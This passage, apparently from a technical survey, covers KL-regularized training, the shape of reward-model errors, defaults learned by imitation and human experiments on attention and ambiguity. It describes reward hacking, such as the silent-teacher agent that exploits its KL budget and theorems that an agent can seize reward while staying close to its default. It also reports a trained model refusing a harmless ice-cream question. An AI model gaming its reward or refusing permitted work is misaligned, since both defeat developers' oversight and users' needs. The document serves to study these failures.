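The same paper also gives a more hopeful result. If the error and true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper bound, then lowering λ towards zero raises expected true utility without limit. The published proof appears to assume part of its conclusion, but the result is easy to check if both tails fall faster than every exponential. In that case, independence splits the exponential formula into one factor for the error and one for true utility, so the agent favours high true utility V by a factor exp(V/λ), regardless of the error.

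Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of true utility, but only responses with a true utility between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest-scoring responses then come almost entirely from that mediocre group, and selecting harder cannot raise average true utility much above 1.

A quantilizer fares better against heavy tails, because its average overestimate is at most 1/q times the default's, whatever the shape of the tail. But it may gain no true utility over the default. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average true utility returns to the default's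 as the threshold rises.

Researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails. Rewards for 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 2 7B looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. The researchers then searched for text with unusually high reward. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the default and gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is far from the exploit in the theorem, which gains a lot of reward while staying close to the default. But they searched only a tiny part of the possible text, and later reward models may differ.

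Bounded rewards rule out this failure because they limit how large any error can be. But they can introduce another failure. For example, an agent that trades stocks would have no reason to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the bound. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining limits on the policy's drift with bounded or reshaped rewards, because neither compensates when the other fails.

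### Defaults learned by imitation

Both the KL budget and the quantilizer assume the default is safe. In practice, the default is often a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an agent can stay close to such a model and still act in ways those people never would.

The simplest reason is that a predictor rarely gives any action zero probability. Suppose the trusted person in the three-action example never acts drastically, but the imitation gives that action a probability of 0.001 because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. An agent within 0.104 nats of the imitation can then act drastically 1.7% of the time. Its divergence from the person is infinite, so a limit measured from the person would prohibit the drastic action, but the limit measured from the imitation only discourages it.

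Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable way the person might behave, gives shorter programs more prior weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. Once something happens that has never happened before, then for any level of expected utility below the best achievable according to the imitator's predictions, some policy exceeds that level with limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the utility function, the new event and one further number, plus a constant, but not on how long the agent goes on acting.

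The proof pairs each program that might describe the person with a slightly longer one. The longer program makes the same predictions until the new event, then switches to pursuing high utility. Both programs fit all earlier observations equally well, so the imitator has to keep giving the longer one non-negligible weight. The agent incurs a KL penalty once, when it makes the switch, and almost none afterwards.

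More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They call the result worrying because they assume that near-maximal reward often requires dangerous behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward.

The idealized imitator is impossible to compute, so they also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the default. They first tried a constant penalty per token (a short piece of text). Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then switched to a fixed budget for the whole 256-token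 conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget early on to start the silence, and continuing it then used little more. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

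A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but it is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The budget therefore has to cover the whole sequence of actions, since a small average per step does not ensure caution.

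The experiment supports part of the theory by showing an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that a predictor would not rule out. It does not show that the best strategies are simple in general, which the theorem requires, and an unhelpfully silent teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe.

Cohen and colleagues do not blame KL divergence itself. They show that a limit on total variation distance would be worse, even with a perfect default, because the agent would move as much probability as the limit allowed to the actions with the highest estimated value. With a limit of 5%, the agent in the example would raise the probability of drastic action by five percentage points, even if the default gave it zero probability.

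One proposal is to use an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is within the same budget of the person. The true model stays in the set with high probability, provided that it was among the candidates at the start and the set is large enough. The agent needs help less and less over time, but nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently, so the proposal remains untested.

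In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use pessimism to make an agent cautious, rather than keeping it close to an imitation. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L, a large loss, is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might plausibly lead to the loss. If its predicted value falls below a threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor. They prove that the agent's average performance catches up with its best mentor's. They also prove that the agent's own optimizing never brings about any event in a class of simple, checkable events before a mentor has done so. The agent's caution depends on the size of L relative to the rewards, so a developer who multiplied the rewards by ten would presumably also have to multiply L by ten to keep the agent equally wary.

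## Experiments with people whose rewards are raised

A developer can set an AI system's information price λ, but experimenters have to infer a person's λ from their choices. They can test whether it stays fixed by raising the rewards. If it does, people should move further from their default as rewards grow, at a rate the theory specifies exactly. If θ, the penalty for distorting the odds, is fixed, people should become warier of ambiguous bets as the stakes rise. Economists have tested these predictions in separate experiments. People did move away from guessing as rewards rose, but far more slowly than a fixed λ implies, and they did not become more pessimistic in general, which a fixed θ implies they should.

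### Judging coloured balls for a larger prize

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people screens of 100 balls, some red and some blue. Each screen was equally likely to have 49 or 51 red balls, and subjects chose between two options, one that paid off if there were 49 and one that paid off if there were 51. A correct choice earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each worth a one-percentage-point chance of winning $40, and a wrong choice earned nothing. The 52 subjects answered 50 questions at each reward level. They had no time limit, so they could have been right every time by counting the balls, but only a very few did.

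Rewarding people with chances of a prize avoids the problem of curved utility for money. According to expected utility theory, a 10% chance of $40 is worth exactly twice as much as a 5% chance, however the person values dollars. Raising the reward from 5 points to 95 therefore multiplies the stakes by 19.

The obvious default is to guess, choosing each option half the time. The rationally inattentive person described by Matějka and McKay has this default at every reward level, because the two options are equally likely to be right and pay the same. For a reward of r points, the exponential formula gives

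P(correct) = exp(r/λ) / ( exp(r/λ) + 1 ),

so the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is r/λ. Economists call this the Shannon model, after Claude Shannon's measure of information. Its only unknown is λ, so one observed accuracy determines the accuracy at every other reward. If people are right 67% of the time for 5 points, the log odds are 0.71 and λ is about 7 points per nat. At 40 points, the log odds should be eight times as large, which means an accuracy of 99.7%.

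| Points for a correct answer | Observed accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the 5-point level | λ implied by observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 45 |
| 70 | 72.5% | over 99.99% | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.99% | 86 |

(The two middle accuracies are averages of the rates that Dean and Neligh report for screens with 49 and 51 red balls.)

People's divergence from guessing rose from 0.06 nats at 5 points to 0.13 at 95, which is the direction the theory predicts. The difference in accuracy between those levels is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also rules out a fixed capacity for attention, where people can use information without penalty up to a limit and can't use any beyond it. Accuracy would then have stayed at 67%, just as an agent with a fixed KL budget behaves the same way whatever the stakes.

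But people's accuracy rose much less with the stakes than a fixed λ predicts. Fitting λ to the 95-point level instead doesn't help, because the model then predicts only 51% accuracy at 5 points. If λ rises as a power of the stakes, these averages suggest a power of about 0.85. A 19-fold increase in stakes then raises λ about 12-fold, so effective precision (the stakes divided by λ) rises by only 55%.

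Suppose λ rose at that rate in the three-action example from earlier sections. At s = 4, the agent would act drastically 3% of the time, instead of 96% with λ fixed. Drastic action would become more likely than waiting at around s = 240 instead of 2.27. The experiment doesn't show that λ would keep rising at this rate so far beyond the rewards people were offered, but the calculation shows how much the predictions depend on λ staying fixed.

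### Could something else explain the slow improvement?

Averaging across subjects can make people look less responsive to rewards than they are. Suppose half the subjects had such a low λ that they were always right, and the other half had such a high λ that they always guessed. Average accuracy would be 75% at every reward level, even though each person's λ was fixed.

Dean and Neligh therefore also tested each subject separately, comparing accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed significantly less improvement than the Shannon model predicts and 8 showed significantly more. Differences between people cannot explain these results. Differences in difficulty between screens could have a similar effect within one person, but Dean and Neligh expect those differences to be small because every screen had 100 balls in random positions.

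Subjects varied a lot. Some stayed close to 50% accuracy at both the lowest and highest rewards, some were close to 100% even for 5 points, and others improved as the reward rose. The Shannon model best described 29% of subjects, another 29% were best described as paying no attention, and the remaining 42% were best described by models that allow a more flexible response to rewards.

Fatigue could also explain the slow improvement, since subjects were more accurate in the first of their four blocks of questions. But the order of the reward levels was random, and the improvement was still too slow when Dean and Neligh left out the first block. Comparing only the 40- and 70-point levels, they found 25 subjects who improved significantly too slowly and 2 who improved too fast.

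People may also misjudge the rewards. Many people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, which would make 95 points seem less than 19 times as good as 5. A common formula for this, due to Drazen Prelec, replaces a probability p with exp(−(−log p)^ρ), where ρ = 1 means no distortion. At ρ = 0.5, a strong distortion, 95 points would seem only 4.5 times as good as 5. With a fixed λ, the predicted accuracy at the highest reward would then be 96%, still far above the 75% observed.

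### A fixed penalty with a different shape

The slow improvement is evidence against a fixed penalty per nat, but people may still have a fixed penalty of some other form. By the argument from two inequalities, an agent with any fixed penalty cannot move closer to its default as rewards rise, so accuracy in this experiment must not fall when the reward goes up. A person who uses information sensibly must also choose each option at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong. If both conditions hold, some information penalty can explain the person's choices.

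Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either condition in 81% of subjects. Another 17% violated only the condition on accuracy, and 2% violated only the condition on sensible use. The researchers acknowledge that the test is undemanding. Someone who ignored the rewards would usually pass, and with 50 questions at each level, a small drop in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

To find a better penalty, they fitted a model in which the penalty is the amount of information raised to a power. A power of 1 gives the Shannon model, and the best estimate was 4.23. At that power, doubling the information a person has acquired makes the penalty for the next small amount about nine times as large. This is plausible for a screen of balls, where a glance gives a rough impression but certainty requires counting. A penalty based on a generalization of Shannon's entropy fitted almost equally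 well. Dean and Neligh (2023), the journal version of the study, again reject penalties proportional to Shannon's measure and favour a model with a more flexible response to rewards.

A penalty of this kind could explain the rise in λ even if it does not depend on the stakes. People who are offered more acquire more information, and each further nat adds more to the penalty than the one before. Alternatively, the penalty for every nat might rise with the reward. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because information and rewards rose together. The difference matters at larger stakes, because a penalty that does not depend on the reward eventually becomes negligible beside it, while one that rises with the reward may not.

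Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, with 23 subjects, gives a separate reason to doubt the KL form. Subjects judged whether a screen had more than 50 red balls, and the number of red balls varied more widely. The Shannon model can't represent the fact that 50 balls look more like 51 than like 60. Since the reward for a correct answer was always $10, the model predicts the same accuracy however close the number was to 50. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50.

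### People's defaults can move

When a KL-regularized agent with a fixed default is given a new option, that option takes some of the probability, so the agent chooses every old option less often. A rationally inattentive person, however, may choose an old option more often, because a valuable new option can make it worth studying the situation, and the person may learn that the old option is better.

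Dean and Neligh tested this with 28 people and the same 49- and 51-ball screens. Subjects could take a sure 50 points or choose an uncertain option that paid 52 or 55 points if the screen had 51 red balls and 30 or 40 points if it had 49. Each point gave a one-percentage-point chance of winning $20. With so little to gain from looking closely, subjects chose the uncertain option on only 28% of the screens where it was better. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Subjects now had a good reason to work out which screen they faced, and they chose the original uncertain option on 56% of the screens where it was better. On the other screens, they chose it only slightly more often (7%, up from 5%), which could be chance.

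So a higher reward for one action can change how often people take a different action whose reward has not changed. This supports the view that people's default changes with the situation, as in rational inattention, rather than staying fixed, as a language model's does in standard RLHF.

In a further experiment, researchers told 54 people in advance that one of two answers was right with a probability of 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 or 0.85. According to the Shannon model, people whose accuracy at even odds was below the stated probability should stop looking at the screen and always give the likelier answer. Depending on the probability, only 27% to 35% of them did so. Among people who should have kept looking, 0% to 13% always gave the likelier answer. People responded to the stronger default in roughly the right way, but most did not rely on it as completely as the model predicts.

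### Other evidence on attention

Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean found in 2013 that people respond less to incentives than the Shannon model implies. Their paper, *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, also introduced the generalized entropy costs that Dean and Neligh later used. Dean and Neligh's paper incorporates parts of this earlier work, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

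Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, asked people whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, and varied the reward for a correct answer in small steps. Someone who guesses is right 20% of the time. With a fixed λ, the chance of a correct answer for reward r would be exp(r/λ) / ( exp(r/λ) + 4 ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 20% towards 100% as r increases.

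More than 85% of subjects behaved consistently with having some information cost, but only just over half did better when rewards were higher. A cost function can fit the subjects who didn't improve, but so can the simpler idea that they look equally hard whatever the reward. Among those who did improve, about two-thirds were best fitted by either the Shannon model or a generalization of it. This doesn't show that λ is fixed, because the generalization also allows performance to change with rewards in other ways.

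About a quarter of the responsive subjects behaved as if information had a fixed cost, so they either acquired it or did without it. Such a person performs at one level until the reward is large enough, then jumps to a higher one. Someone who observed them only at low rewards would conclude that they don't respond to rewards. The KL-regularized agent in the three-action example was hard to predict for a similar reason, though its behaviour changed quickly rather than in a single jump.

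Most of these experiments raise the reward for being right, whatever the right answer is. Dean and Neligh describe an experiment by Sandro Ambuehl (2017) that instead raised the reward for one particular action, taking part in a transaction whose consequences people could learn about. People then skewed their search towards reasons to take part. They more often accepted when they should have refused, and less often refused when they should have accepted. This is closer to the worry about caution, because the higher reward led people to overlook reasons to refuse.

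Evidence from outside the laboratory is less precise. Dean and Neligh cite a field experiment in labour and housing markets by Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2016), which supports the idea that people allocate attention rationally. But the experiment was not designed to test the conditions that characterize the theory, and it does not show how fast an information price changes with the stakes.

### Doubling the prize in an ambiguous bet

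The most direct test of how stakes affect attitudes to ambiguity comes from Addis Ababa University. In *Stake effects on ambiguity attitudes for gains and losses*, Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues (2017) offered students bets on drawing certain numbers from one of two urns, each holding eight balls. In one urn, each ball had a different number. In the other, some numbers could be missing and others repeated, so the chance of winning was unknown. The students chose between each bet and a series of sure amounts, and their choices showed what sure amount they considered as good as the bet.

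The main prize was 120 birr for one group and 240 for another. 120 birr had the buying power of about €20 and was 20–25% of a typical participant's monthly spending. Students also faced bets in which they could lose the same amounts from money the experimenters had given them. After the researchers excluded people whose answers showed confusion, 64 students remained in the low-stakes group and 49 in the high-stakes group.

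They measured ambiguity aversion by how much less a student valued a bet on the unknown urn than the matching bet on the known one.

| Type of bet | Ambiguity aversion when stakes double | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Small chance of a gain | Lower | 0.083 |
| Large chance of a gain | Higher | 0.002 |
| Small chance of a loss | Higher | 0.006 |
| Large chance of a loss | Lower | 0.028 |

Students at higher stakes reacted more strongly to the difference between impossible and barely possible outcomes, and between nearly certain and certain ones, but less to differences between intermediate probabilities. Averaged over all probabilities, ambiguity aversion did not change significantly for either gains or losses.

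Multiplier preferences with a fixed θ explain only half of this pattern. At low stakes, the model deducts a share of the prize for doubt, roughly q(1−q)u/(2θ), where q is the agent's best guess at the chance of winning and u is the utility of the prize. This share is the same at q = 1/8 as at q = 7/8, and it doubles at both when u doubles. The model therefore correctly predicts that aversion rises with the stakes for large chances of a gain, but wrongly predicts the same for small chances. Maxmin with a fixed set of probabilities predicts no change if utility is proportional to money. The results favour models in which the weight people give to a likelihood can depend on the size of the prize, although Bouchouicha and colleagues did not fit such a model.

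The prizes are money, so curved utility could produce part of the result. Suppose a student always treats a 7/8 chance from the unknown urn as a 3/4 chance, and has a utility of 1 − exp(−x/100) for x birr. With a prize of 120 birr, the student values the known bet at 94.5 birr and the unknown one at 74.3, a gap of 17% of the prize. With 240 birr, the values are 158.8 and 114.6, and the gap is 18%. The student seems more ambiguity-averse at the higher prize, although only the prize has changed. However, this kind of curvature would also make ambiguity seeking at small chances look weaker at the higher prize, so it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

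The students also became more averse to known risks at all probabilities as the gains doubled. Bouchouicha and colleagues note that earlier experiments in India, China, France and the United States found the same for gains. People offered larger sums may therefore refuse more gambles even if they distrust the odds no more than before.

### Raising the chance of winning instead of the prize

In *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, Baillon and Placido kept the prize at €30 and varied only the chance of winning it, which avoided the problem of curved utility. They recruited 78 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam and analysed the choices of 70, leaving out 8 who repeatedly chose options that were clearly worse.

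The basic urn had 20 balls: 5 red, 5 black and 10 yellow or green in an unknown mix. Subjects chose between each bet and various known chances of winning the same €30, which showed what known chance they considered as good as the bet. Suppose someone considers a bet on yellow as good as a known 20% chance. If red also wins, the chance of winning rises by 25 percentage points, whatever the mix of yellow and green. A person with constant absolute ambiguity aversion should then consider the new bet as good as a known 45% chance.

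If the experimenters remove the red and black balls instead, the chance of drawing yellow doubles, again whatever the mix. This is the same as raising the stakes factor to 2, because it doubles the bet's expected utility in every state, measured from the utility of winning nothing. A person with constant relative ambiguity aversion should consider this bet as good as a 40% chance.

On average, subjects became less ambiguity-averse in both kinds of test. Adding a fixed chance of winning to a bet raised the known chance that subjects considered equivalent by 2 to 4 percentage points more than constant absolute aversion predicts. Multiplying the chance of winning raised the equivalent known chance more than proportionally. The results were in the same direction in all four tests of the first kind and all six of the second.

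| Aversion as bets improve | Fixed addition to the chance of winning | Multiplication of the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 31 people | 34 people |
| Constant | 29 people | 26 people |
| Increasing | 10 people | 10 people |

The first column of results counts against maxmin and multiplier preferences, since both imply constant absolute aversion. The second column is more of a problem for a fixed θ, because the results go in the opposite direction from what a fixed θ predicts. For example, suppose an agent with multiplier preferences considers every possible mix equally likely and has θ equal to a quarter of the utility of the prize. Its equivalent chance for yellow in the 20-ball urn is 3 percentage points more than half its equivalent chance for yellow without the red and black balls. The subjects' equivalent chance in the 20-ball urn was 3 points less than half their chance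 without those balls.

Probability weighting also distorts that comparison the most. In the comparison it distorts least, the subjects were about 1 point below half, and the same agent would be 0.4 points above half. Baillon and Placido warn that the average effects are so small that probability weighting could have produced them. So when they classified individuals, they left out the comparisons most sensitive to probability weighting, and counted people as departing from constant aversion only if they did so by more than 5%. Decreasing aversion was still more common than increasing aversion.

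The results favour a flexible version of the smooth ambiguity model, in which the function φ bends less at higher levels of utility, even relative to the size of those levels. But they depend on the source of ambiguity. When Baillon and Placido made the urn's contents depend on whether the Dutch stock index rose or fell, subjects showed no ambiguity aversion on average, so there was none for higher stakes to change.

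The results differ again when people become richer instead of receiving better chances. Baillon and Placido combined the results on risk and ambiguity to predict how extra wealth would change ambiguity aversion in the 50 subjects whose attitude to known risks would not change with wealth. They classified 18 as less averse when richer, 18 as equally averse and 14 as more averse. The predicted effect depended on how a person's utility curved as well as on their distrust of the odds.

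### When two experts disagree

In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti (2016) studied a more familiar kind of ambiguity, in which experts disagree about the odds. In a laboratory experiment at Bocconi University, 189 people chose between bets and sure amounts of money, and between two kinds of bet. One kind used an urn with a known mix of red and black balls. The other used an urn whose contents and size were unknown, with two experts each giving an assessment of the mix. Subjects could win up to €35 in addition to a €5 fee.

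The researchers used these choices to estimate two utility functions, one for known odds and one for doubt about which expert was right. In the smooth model, people are ambiguity-averse if the second function is more curved than the first. Subjects disliked both kinds of uncertainty but disliked doubt about the experts more.

In one study, participants' ambiguity aversion fell when the same amount was added to every utility, and stayed constant when every utility was multiplied by the same factor. Berger and Bosetti (2020) report the same two findings in *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty*. The methods are so similar that the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence.

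This pattern fits a smooth model in which φ is a power function, such as a square root. It is also consistent with confidence preferences, but not with maxmin or multiplier preferences, since both imply constant absolute aversion.

Berger and Bosetti also checked whether people dislike ambiguity only because they find two stages of uncertainty confusing. In one bet, a fair coin decided whether an urn would contain only red balls or only black ones. In another, two experts disagreed about the urn, one believing that all the balls were red and the other that they were all black. Most subjects treated the coin toss like an ordinary even chance but did not treat the experts' disagreement that way. This suggests that people distrust the odds themselves, at least when the problem is simple. A group of 91 negotiators, researchers and others at the 2015 United Nations climate conference took part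 in this check, but not in the tasks used to estimate how aversion changes.

The experts never appeared in person, and subjects may have imagined mixes other than the two they heard about. The estimates also rely on the smooth model, so they show which version of that model fits best, but not that the model fits better than the alternatives.

### Comparing attention with ambiguity

The two kinds of experiment can be compared by asking how the relevant price would have to change for a KL formula to fit.

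| Study | What changed | Result | Price needed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Neligh | Reward for a correct answer | Accuracy rose slowly | λ rises a little more slowly than the stakes |
| Bouchouicha and colleagues | Money prize | No change in average ambiguity aversion | No single θ fits all probabilities |
| Baillon and Placido | Chance of a fixed prize | Relative aversion fell | θ rises faster than the stakes |
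| Berger and Bosetti | Utility, through fitted functions | Relative aversion stayed constant | θ rises in proportion to the stakes |

In the studies of attention, λ rose almost as fast as the stakes, but people still moved away from guessing. In two of the three studies of ambiguity, people's pessimism stayed proportionate or declined, so θ would have to rise at least as fast as the stakes. A model that holds λ and θ fixed therefore exaggerates both how far people move from the default and how much more pessimistic they become. The evidence about λ is stronger, because the gap between the prediction and the result was very large and appeared within individuals. The evidence about θ comes from small effects, and the studies disagree about whether relative aversion to ambiguity falls or stays constant.

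None of these experiments measured both λ and θ in the same people. Someone whose λ rises slowly with the stakes might have a θ that rises quickly or hardly changes. The combined agent of Grau-Moya and colleagues would behave very differently in these two cases, so combining averages from separate groups would be a guess.

The payments were also small. Dean and Neligh paid each subject for one randomly chosen question out of the 200 in the main experiment, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest. This is a large proportional increase, but it reveals little about how someone would deliberate over buying a house or choosing a medical treatment. The Ethiopian prizes were a much larger share of people's spending, but they only doubled.

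In the ball and dot experiments, a correct answer earned the promised reward, so paying more attention could only help people, apart from the effort it took. The experiments included no option that looked excellent because of a mistaken estimate and did more harm as the stakes rose. With such an option, people's slow response to rewards might protect them, but it might also stop them from thinking long enough to notice the mistake.

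The experiments also did not measure anyone's default policy. In the ball experiment, the even split between answers comes from theory, and the subjects did not follow it exactly. They chose one option about 57% of the time at the lowest reward and 53% at the highest, although each option was right half the time. The ambiguity experiments have no default, so they cannot show whether people moved away from one. To test closeness to the default directly, an experimenter would have to record how often people take each action out of habit, when little is at stake, and then multiply the rewards for the same actions.

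## Reward size and the KL penalty in trained AI systems

Developers who train a language model with a KL penalty know both the default and λ. Experiments that lower λ give some idea, by the scaling identity, of what larger training rewards would do. But many training methods rescale rewards automatically, which can cancel the extra weight a developer gives to important decisions.

### The penalty acts during training

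The reward and the KL penalty are used only during training. A deployed model is a fixed set of weights that contains no λ and receives no reward. If a user writes that ten million dollars depend on the answer, that statement is part of the prompt. It may change the response, but it doesn't multiply a reward, so the identity can't be used to predict its effect.

The identity does predict how training affects different prompts. The exponential formula applies to each prompt separately with the same λ, but rewards are more spread out on some prompts than on others. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that training shifts the log odds between two responses by the difference in their rewards divided by λ. A prompt whose rewards are ten times as far apart is therefore like the same prompt at ten times the stakes. If the model stays close to its default,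 its KL divergence from that default is about 100 times as large on that prompt.

In RLHF, the spread of rewards need not reflect how much depends on the answer. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. Suppose the starting model gives the better of two answers 10% of the time on each of two prompts, and λ is 1. On the first prompt, 99% of people prefer the better answer, so the rewards differ by log 99, or 4.6. Training raises that answer's probability to 92%, and the KL divergence from the starting model is 1.83 nats. On the second prompt, only 60% of people prefer the better answer, so the rewards differ by 0.41. Training raises that answer's probability to 14%, and the divergence is 0.009 nats.

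People could easily agree on a spelling question and disagree about a contested medical decision. Training on rewards that reflect how much people agree moves the model furthest where they agree most, whether or not the question is important.

On the second prompt, the trained model still gives the worse answer 86% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that this is a correct solution to the KL-regularized problem, because the penalty outweighs the small difference in reward. In this example, the better answer is the more likely one only if λ is below 0.18.

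These calculations assume that the model can learn a separate policy for each prompt. In practice, the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so large rewards on one prompt can change its behaviour on others.

### Experiments that vary the price

The effect of a KL coefficient depends on the units of the reward. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, fine-tuned three sizes of the language model GPT-2 so that its word probabilities would better predict how long people look at each word. They tried coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500. The nonzero values are much larger than is usual in RLHF because the reward was minus the squared prediction error, which runs into the thousands when reading times are measured in milliseconds. If they had measured reading times in seconds, every reward would have been a million times smaller, and a coefficient of 0.0005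 would have had the same effect as 500.

With higher coefficients, the models stayed closer to their starting point and improved less at predicting reading times, although they still improved at a coefficient of 500. The penalty in this experiment was D(π0‖π) instead of D(π‖π0), so the exponential formula doesn't apply. The scaling identity still applies because it holds for any penalty with a fixed weight.

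Models kept close to the default by a KL penalty sometimes wrote less varied text than models trained without one. Kiegeland and colleagues measured the share of distinct words in text from nine combinations of model and dataset. In five, the model trained with a penalty coefficient of 500 had a lower share than the one trained with no penalty.

An ideal KL-regularized agent can't earn less reward when λ falls, by the argument from two inequalities. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *SuperHF* when they varied λ in RLHF. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose, and scored the responses with a reward model.

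| KL coefficient λ | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 |
| 0.10 | −2.77 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 |
| 0.20 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | −2.07 |
| 0.30 | −2.21 |
| 0.40 | −2.13 |

When the KL coefficient λ is above 0.20, lower values mostly go with higher rewards, as the theory predicts. Below 0.20 the pattern reverses, which Mukobi and colleagues attribute to unstable training. In a wider search over training settings, 37% of their RLHF runs diverged. The choice of settings may also have favoured 0.20, since they used that value in their main RLHF runs and kept the other settings from their best run while varying λ. The models trained with low λ evidently did not reach the best policy for their objective, so their scores are weak evidence of how that policy would behave.

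The same paper introduces another training method, SuperHF, which did earn its highest reward without a penalty. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that response with a KL penalty. When the penalty coefficient was 0, the responses became nearly identical. One model trained this way was asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream and replied that the user had violated community standards. At a coefficient of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the responses stayed almost as varied as before training.

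Although SuperHF has a KL coefficient, multiplying the rewards would not change its results. The method uses rewards only to pick the best of 16 responses, and multiplying them doesn't change which response is best. The coefficient sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to imitating the chosen response, so lowering the coefficient isn't equivalent to raising the stakes.

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a new method that builds the exponential formula into the model's estimate of each next token's value. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts and to answer users in dialogue. As they varied λ, both methods produced similar combinations of reward and divergence. Reward did not rise steadily with divergence with either method, which they attributed to noise.

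GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, nevertheless preferred the new method's responses at every coefficient tested. Each task had only 32 test prompts, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. If the advantage is real, two models with similar rewards and similar divergences from their default can still differ in quality.

The effect of regularization depends on what it pulls the model towards, as well as on its coefficient. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards the starting model, with an entropy bonus, which pulls it towards random text. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize posts. With the entropy bonus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes over-optimized whatever the coefficient, meaning that they gained reward at the expense of quality. Training with a KL penalty stayed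 stable at that rate.

At a tenth of that learning rate, the smallest model trained stably, but it did about as well without an entropy bonus. The middle-sized model failed at every coefficient. Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus grows when the model makes its own responses less likely. They ran each configuration once, so some differences between model sizes could be due to chance. Still, the middle-sized model degraded badly at divergences that the smallest model tolerated, so a number of nats that is safe for one model may be too many for another.

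### Reward and the square root of divergence

The first small departure from the default gains the most reward per nat. At low precision k, the divergence is about ½ k² Var0(r), as noted earlier, and the average reward rises by about k Var0(r). Eliminating k gives

gain in reward ≈ σ0 √(2D),

where σ0 is the standard deviation of reward under the default. Twice the gain requires four times the divergence.

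In the three-action example, σ0 is 0.31. The formula is within 2% of the true gain at k = 0.1. At k = 1 it gives 0.14, compared with a true gain of 0.17, and at k = 4 it gives 1.1, compared with 2.8. The estimate at k = 4 is too low because the agent's rewards vary more once it sometimes acts drastically. If rewards under the default follow a normal distribution, the variance stays constant as k rises, so the formula is exact.

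Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed a roughly linear relation between reward and √D during training, where D is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller models to imitate it. When they optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, the true reward first rose and then fell. They fitted the gain in true reward from reinforcement learning with the formula d(a − b log d), where d is √D and a and b depend on the reward model.

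This formula gives a rough estimate of how higher stakes could affect the true gain. With normally distributed rewards, d is proportional to s/λ, so doubling the stakes doubles d. If a developer has chosen λ to maximize the true gain, doubling the rewards without changing λ would lose 39% of that gain, and quadrupling them would leave the model worse than it was before training. The prediction combines two approximations, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but it does show that a well-chosen λ can become a bad one after a modest change in the size of the rewards.

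### Devices that cancel the size of rewards

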